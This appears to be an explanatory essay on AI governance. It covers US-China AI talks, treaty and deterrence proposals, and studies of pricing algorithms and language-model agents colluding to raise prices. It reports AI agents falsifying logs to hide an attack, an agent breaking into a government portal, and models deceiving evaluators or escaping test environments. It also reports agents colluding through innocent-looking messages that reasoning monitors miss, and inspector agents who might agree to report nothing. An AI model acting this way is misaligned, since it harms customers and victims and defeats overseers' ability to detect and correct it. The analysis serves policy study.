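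Regulation can also burden small companies more than large ones. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative news site, argues that established firms can absorb the costs and have more influence over the standards. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this by exempting small developers. But it would still cover a new company that spent $1 billion a year on research and had little revenue, the kind of challenger most likely to threaten the leaders.

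The Blaze also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and no disaster followed its release. That is a fair reason to demand evidence for each new warning, but weaker grounds for doubting the current one, because Amodei's fears in 2026 rested partly on an attack that AI agents had already carried out.

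The objection that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits is harder to answer. Amodei mentions in his own essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some people will die because of a slowdown of a year or two. Existing models would stay available under the 70% rule, perhaps at lower prices, but patients would wait longer for any discoveries made with newer models.

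Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. The argument about authoritarian states applies to American companies stopping alone. It does not settle whether a pause that bound every country would be desirable, a question Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer.

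## What could the United States and China agree on?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow AI development alone for about a year before Chinese developers caught up. A longer slowdown would need the two governments to agree, and by December 2026 they had agreed on little beyond continuing to talk.

### What they had agreed by December 2026

AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023. Officials from the two countries held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Xi met Donald Trump three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

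Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI in their regular trade consultations shortly before the Washington meeting. Discussing tariffs and AI accidents in the same talks makes it easier to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks on safety.

In Washington the two presidents set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

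Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions.

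The understanding that humans must take part in military decisions therefore rests on Scott Bessent's description of it, and he gave two versions in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defence system that shot down an incoming missile on its own would break the first rule but not the second. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check.

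The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump expects Xi to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The table lists what the two governments have discussed or others have proposed, starting with what asks least of them.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What it limits | Answer to a breach | What each side gives up |
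|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Both governments, and the companies that report to them | Nothing | None agreed | Some secrecy about accidents |
| Shared testing methods | Official testing bodies | Nothing, unless both adopt a pass mark | Stop sharing | Hints about which dangers each can test for |
| Joint research on verification | Research teams | Nothing yet | End the project | Some knowledge of how each would monitor the other |
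| Humans in major military operations | Both armed forces | Attacks that a machine launches alone | None agreed | Some speed in war |
| Draft treaty on training and chips | In the end, every country | Training, chip clusters and some research | Sanctions, then disruption | More capable AI, perhaps for decades |

### Warning each other about accidents

An incident channel would be most useful when an AI system in one country damages something in the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and they tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects it would take something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

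Triolo adds that each government would first need a law or system that makes its companies report serious incidents. Anthropic's June proposal for American law would have allowed companies 15 days to report them, which is far too slow for this purpose.

An example shows why domestic reporting matters. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack closes hospitals in one country, and its government thinks the other side is equally likely to have caused it by accident or on purpose. A government whose AI had an accident would send a notice saying so 80% of the time. One that had ordered the attack would falsely report an accident 40% of the time. Receiving a notice then lowers the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 33%, while receiving none raises it to 75%.

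Now suppose companies hide half of their accidents from their own government. An honest government would then send a notice only 40% of the time, as often as a dishonest one, so the notice would carry no information about the government's honesty. A government could come under suspicion because its companies had hidden accidents from it.

Notices would also expose weaknesses. A useful warning might have to explain how an agent escaped, and the rival could use the same method. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well both sides protect such information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would treat accidents during research separately from deliberate attacks, and quickly refer anything that touched nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

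Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits. Incident notices avoid this problem because neither side has to slow down.

### Testing and verifying together

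Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, meaning that each side pursues a shared aim separately. They use "collaboration" only for joint work, such as the test that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together.

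Joint tests would be much harder for rivals. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may contain secrets about those weapons. Some safety research, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, also makes models more capable, so the side that is ahead may worry that shared safety work will help its rival catch up. Either side could also hide a back door in software that the two develop together.

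Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation between rivals. A government can prove its compliance only with a method its rival trusts, so it has less reason to keep the method secret. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

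The Open Skies Treaty offers a way to handle distrust of monitoring equipment. Its members could fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, using only agreed sensors. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight or insist on supplying its own. A government asked to let a rival attach monitoring devices to its data centres might want similar rights.

The United States and China already have researchers who could staff a joint project on verification. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has supplied more co-authors for American work on AI safety than any other country. Their governments have cooperated far less. A small project would require little of either government, and it would start the years of research that a stronger agreement needs.

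### Limiting training and chips

Rules that limit what developers may do would require much more of both countries. A modest version might borrow from the AI Futures Project's proposals for American companies, such as the nine-month wait before companies may use a new model to help with AI research. But both countries would have to let auditors into their laboratories.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a far stricter draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead through an executive council. The council could later admit other powerful states. Its main rules are:

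- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- Any group of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on more capable general AI, or on methods that would defeat the monitoring. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars remain legal.

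The limit would constrain developers immediately, because even fairly modest models exceed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Existing models would stay in use.

The research ban is the most unusual part, and a calculation shows why Scher and colleagues think it is needed. At the rate used earlier for an H100, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, the same 16 chips would need about 200 days to match the ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today. If the improvement were sixfold each year, as a later estimate suggests, they would need 50 days.

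Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Inspectors could not know what each of them was thinking, but would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI projects. They might have little time, because a country that openly quit the agreement and seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues accept that a breakout would be quick if the chips still existed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade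 or more, but would also make it harder to persuade countries to accept the treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their powers to track researchers and chips. They argue that racing to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

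The limit is a fixed number of operations, so the United States could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train bigger models, and Scher and colleagues say it would give up its lead. A limit set as a share of each country's compute would preserve that lead, just as a percentage rule for companies would favour the largest. China would therefore have reason to prefer a fixed number and the United States a percentage, even if both wanted to slow down.

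Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be an early stage, and joint research on verification would then prepare for the later ones. A short delay would be easier to negotiate than a halt of unknown length, but they think five years might not be enough to learn how to align a superintelligent system.

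### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can restrain one another without signing an agreement. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that tried to become the only owner of superintelligence could expect its rivals to spy on the project and then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they might launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

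Neither side signs such an arrangement, and it limits only projects that frighten a rival enough to act. Each side leaves its own data centres open to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. VOA notes that Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, which makes him responsible for the kind of project a rival might want to sabotage.

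Deterrence by threat of sabotage is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or admit inspectors. Its weakness is in deciding when to act. Suppose state A would lose 100 if B's project succeeded, sabotage would have a 50% chance of stopping the project, and A would lose 15 from B's retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if A thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of success. If A thinks the chance is lower, as Beijing may well do, B can work undisturbed.

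Waiting for better evidence may make sabotage less effective. If B spread its project over many sites while A waited, so that sabotage had only a 20% chance of working, A would need to be more than 75% sure before acting. Mazarr makes a similar objection, that neither country could destroy hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hidden progress in algorithms makes the problem worse, because A may not know that there is a project to attack.

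A false alarm could also lead to an attack, because an ordinary commercial training run might look like a bid for dominance and nobody has agreed on how large or capable a project may become before it justifies an attack. The MIRI draft also relies on the threat of disruption, but it would allow disruption only after a country has broken a written rule and inspectors have supplied evidence. A treaty and deterrence can therefore work together, since the threat gives both sides a reason to comply and inspections make a mistaken attack less likely.

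### What each government says it wants

Trump wants to manage the risks without losing the lead. He said in November that super intelligence "may be too super", which is why he and Xi wanted guardrails. But he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA, and repeated that whoever wins will win everything. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, incident notices are welcome because they protect Americans without slowing American companies. MIRI's treaty would give up the American lead, which the administration most wants to keep.

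At the White House in September, Xi instead described the race as a healthy competition in which each side tries to catch up with the other, with no final winner or loser, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He consistently says that AI must remain under human control. These statements don't commit China to any limit, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in saying that nobody needs to win.

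Chinese officials are suspicious of proposals that combine safety with American leadership. Amodei's September essay called for pacing, but also for blocking chip sales to China. When a reporter asked about this two days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst whom The Indian Express interviewed, points out that the spokesman was replying to Amodei's framing and did not say what Beijing thinks of any particular way to slow down.

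Some Chinese scholars say much the same about the summits. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but expected no real change in American strategy, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Fudan University's AI governance centre was more hopeful after the May summit, writing that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising (Fudan University, 2026).

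China's attitude to nuclear talks suggests how it might treat a cap on AI. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times said that three-way negotiations were neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remained far smaller than those of the other two countries. If China's government reasons the same way about AI, it would probably reject a freeze that preserved America's lead in computing power.

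### What Chinese rules already cover

The two governments agree more about the dangers than about what to do. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a Chinese national standards committee warns of models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, and asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September, China's internet regulator also called for vigilance against frontier models that break out of controlled environments. The committee then issued a draft guide on developing AI agents securely.

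These documents are only guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public. These companies may have to pass a security assessment and register their services before launch, and officials can inspect their training data and algorithms. Zhao explains that no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model, the way METR's team does at Anthropic.

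Chinese regulators have legal powers over training data that American officials mostly lack, which affects what the two countries could check on each other's behalf. China could use these powers to enforce some commitments quickly, but they are weakest for models that a company uses only internally, which could speed up its research without the public ever seeing them. Both countries would need new rules for reporting incidents involving such models.

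Open models create another gap. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and Zhao notes that this may not clearly count as offering a service to the public. The developer cannot withdraw weights that others have downloaded, so a treaty could not recall models already released, though it could limit future ones.

Chinese AI developers also face commercial pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the stock market, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing. Zhao thinks companies that have to show growth will release products faster, while those that cannot afford enough computing power may postpone training. So Beijing would face some of the same resistance from its companies as Washington does, although it has more power to overrule them.

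### Export controls as pressure and as an obstacle

Access to American chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for limits. By November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips through data centres in other countries. Its rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

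Giving China access to chips could make an agreement easier to keep. In the earlier example with a temptation payoff of 15, cooperation needed a detection probability q of 0.67. If access to chips raised China's reward for cooperating from 3 to 4, the required q would fall to 0.41, because China would lose more if the United States caught it cheating.

But China would keep the chips it had already bought after breaking the agreement, and it could use them to cheat. If they raised the temptation from 15 to 25, the required q would be 0.78, worse than with no sales. Rented computing power avoids much of this problem because the owner can switch it off. For bargaining, the overseas data centres that the November rule targets would therefore be a better offer than chips sold outright.

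The controls also put less pressure on China if it can manage without American chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own industry, though he thinks they are many years behind. Trump said that if America did not sell chips, China would make its own. China would presumably trust its own chips more than American ones for inspections, but inspectors would find them harder to count, because the United States can trace Nvidia's sales but not Huawei's. Controls that push China towards its own chips may therefore delay Chinese AI now and make a later agreement harder to verify.

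The United States has not yet made China's access to chips depend on its conduct. Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China would then get them whether or not it had agreed to anything. Trump's advisers also disagree about selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured it, while Bessent has taken a harder line.

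Even a clear offer would face the commitment problem. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats in the Congress that takes office in January to push for stricter controls. A president with two years left in office cannot easily promise that China will still have access to chips in five years. Beijing might respond by making its own concessions as easy to reverse as Washington's.

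China can also apply pressure, because it controls much of the supply of rare earths and of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for electronics. It suspended a ban on exporting some of these minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, advises Beijing to negotiate "night and day" before Miami and not to reimpose controls on rare earths.

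Either government could use these threats to get better terms on AI, but the threats could lead to retaliation that ends the talks. AI chips did not appear in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Keeping the incident channel separate from the trade dispute would protect it, but the dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and separating them would remove the chance to exchange chips for inspections.

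### The other countries they would need

An agreement between only two governments might not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped development, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developers would reach the current frontier in a couple of years. They expect most countries would join if the two agreed, and suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States and China, now divided over export controls on chips, would together impose those controls and sanctions on states that refused.

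Some smaller countries already matter because of where the chips are. A treaty on compute would need the cooperation of the places that house large data centres, including those the November rule covers, and of the few that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Singapore or Malaysia could reasonably ask for something in return for letting inspectors in, since their companies would lose business so that the United States and China could trust each other.

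Other governments have good reason to be included in the modest agreements too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health data. The arrangement that Trump and Xi announced would not oblige anyone to warn Canberra of an American accident in Australia, although the same accident in Shanghai might lead to a call to Beijing. The two powers could extend the channel to any government whose systems an AI agent had entered. This would require little of them, and they could do it before settling anything about chips or training.

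## When does easier coordination harm everyone else?

When two governments agree to warn only each other about AI accidents, countries outside the deal are no worse off, but drivers lose when the only two petrol stations in an area cooperate to keep their prices high. The stations are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other until the other responds. So whatever helps rival states keep a treaty (patience, quick detection, a believable threat to retaliate) also helps the stations overcharge their customers.

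Dafoe and colleagues accept that better cooperation helps those who cooperate but can hurt everyone else. Their examples include bidders who rig an auction and criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with strangers.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two pricing programs competed in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table had 3,375 entries (225 possible pairs × 15 prices). The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time. Nobody programmed them to collude, and they could not communicate.

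In 1,000 sessions for each setting, average profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

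The programs never learned the grim trigger, under which one violation ends cooperation for good. Both kept experimenting, so under that strategy one would soon have cut its price by chance and started a permanent price war. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs put much less weight on future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. It also fell with more sellers, from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

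In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel reply that Q-learning takes far too long to matter to a real firm. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 590 days for a shop that changed its prices every minute. They add that both firms have to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. Firms would probably need an ordinary cartel agreement first to synchronise so closely.

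### German petrol stations

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed within four weeks: how often it changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. About a fifth of stations qualified. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect profits, so the team used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the software's effect.

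In a summary, team members Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average rise in margins at about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the rise was almost 40% compared with places where none did. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

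This is stronger evidence than a simulation, and the pattern is what one would expect if the software punished price cuts. But the researchers could not see the software and do not know whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, one supplier's program might have been setting prices for both sides.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. The agents saw recent prices, their own sales and profits, and their own earlier notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

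Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. Agents whose prompt repeated the aim of making a profit earned close to what a monopolist would. The other prompt added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, and prices were lower than with the first. To test whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

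However, high prices do not prove that anyone would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. They prompted nine language models, without training them, and judged that only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

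Many of the other models charged high prices because they misread the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should have no effect, six of seven results changed. They also showed that a model told to consider only the current round produced the statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment.

Tran and Yu then trained small models against different rivals. Two kinds of trained agent charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with their own copies. One kind never responded to a price cut, so a rival could profit by undercutting it. The other matched cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. An official looking only at prices and profits could not have told the two apart, and customers would have paid the same either way.

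Collusion also depends on which sellers are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
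| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Simple theory predicts that collusion is harder with more sellers. Suppose the cheapest of n sellers takes every customer, rivals notice a price cut at once, and profits vanish for good after a cut. High prices last only if d, the weight sellers give to the next period's profits relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. The result for three agents does not fit a steady decline in collusion, but collusion had collapsed by five agents. A difference in ability between agents did not help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

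In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, while those that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated only occasionally moved towards the competitive price. So checking an agent's instructions would not be enough to predict what it will charge.

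### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements, and sellers whose programs only monitor one another's prices have not made one. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries.

Shared software is easier to challenge, because a program that takes private data from several competitors can coordinate them as a human go-between would. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which makes pricing software for apartment buildings, claiming that landlords used it to raise rents together. Another group sued Las Vegas hotel operators over a program named Rainmaker. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage targeted the sharing of information, and Keppo and colleagues think their result for unequal data supports that approach.

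Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Tran and Yu's method does roughly this, although they acknowledge that designers can also learn from it what an auditor will look for.

Letting agents exchange messages also makes it easier for them to collude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded through the channels available to them. A human supervisor might miss this if the messages looked innocent, and Tran and Yu cite research showing that monitoring the agents' written reasoning misses it too. Messages that look incriminating can also mislead. In Tran and Yu's simulated trading market, agents often proposed acting together, but none punished a trader that deviated. Governments that let AI agents inspect each other's conduct would face the same problem,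 since two inspectors could agree to report nothing. Testing what agents do when one of them cheats gives better evidence of collusion than reading what they write.

### When the members are states or AI developers

A pact between the two leading AI powers could leave countries that hadn't signed it worse off, even if it made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to an outside country, and the pact lowered the chance of it from 5% to 2%. The country would gain 3 units on average. If the pact also delayed useful technology, and the country lost 2 units from the delay, it would still be better off by 1. But if the two powers also stopped it from building its own advanced models, and it lost another 2 units, it would be worse off than with no pact.

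The leaders could have an honest reason for such a ban, since others who carried on might reach the frontier in a couple of years and bring back the danger. But the ban would also protect the leaders' position, much as a cartel does by keeping new sellers out. Outsiders would have better grounds to believe the honest reason if the leaders accepted the same limits, let others join on equal terms and showed them the inspection results.

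Two powers could also cooperate without making anyone safer. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language models that sold several products and divided the market among themselves. Two governments might similarly agree to supply AI only to their own allies. They could keep racing to build better models, while smaller countries would lose the chance to bargain with one supplier against the other.

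### Cooperation and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues warn that many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. Understanding what another party needs helps a negotiator find a fair deal, but it also reveals where that party is vulnerable. Learning to recognise lies and to be believed also makes a negotiator better at lying. Even good agreements often rely on coercion. A contract, for example, works partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it. Training AI systems in competing groups might be an effective way to teach them to cooperate, but they would probably learn to compete and coerce as well.

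Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suppose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. One reason is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point out that larger cooperative structures, from cells to states, have tended to do better than smaller, rivalrous ones.

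The argument depends on the gains being widely shared, and in the pricing experiments they were not. The sellers had agents, and the simulated customers could not organise a boycott. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests already find it easier to act together than large ones do. The public might therefore benefit most from better coordination tools. But if a few companies get these tools years earlier, they could do a lot of harm before the public catches up.

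### Can developers build only the good tools?

Forethought wants to speed up some kinds of coordination technology, but not all. It warns that AI companies could collude against the rest of society, and that confidential tools in particular could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. It favours what it calls "defense-favoured" tools, and thinks the risk of misuse is low for open group discussions and for widely available software that finds loopholes in an organisation's rules. It argues that careful developers should start early because people will build coordination tools anyway, and that the world may need these tools to handle advanced AI safely. It says it does not yet know which versions are best.

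Dafoe and colleagues look for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest commitments that all sides make together, such as legal contracts, instead of threats that one side can make alone. They also mention trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations. Legal contracts seem the safest of these, because a court can refuse to enforce a harmful one, but a cartel could use a trusted mediator or such hardware as easily as two governments could.

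The confidential auditor described earlier is the hardest case. Two governments might use one to check missile factories without exposing military secrets, and two companies might use one to check that neither was secretly offering discounts. One way to separate these uses is to keep the data secret but publish the questions the auditor answers, because governments could usually disclose that they were counting banned missiles, while a cartel could not disclose that it was enforcing a fixed price. A company that ran such auditors could refuse any job whose questions were not public.

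That rule would work only while a few companies controlled the technology, since anyone with their own copy could ignore it. Governments may also want to keep some questions secret, because the questions would reveal what they suspect.

As with secret training runs, AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a conspiracy and might report it. If only five people knew, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone would report it would be about 5%.

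The best-documented harm requires no special tools. The pricing agents in these experiments used ordinary learning methods or general-purpose language models, and most coordinated through prices alone, so withholding confidential auditors or automated negotiators would not have stopped them. More competitors, less sharing of private data, and tests of how agents respond to a price cut would protect customers better.
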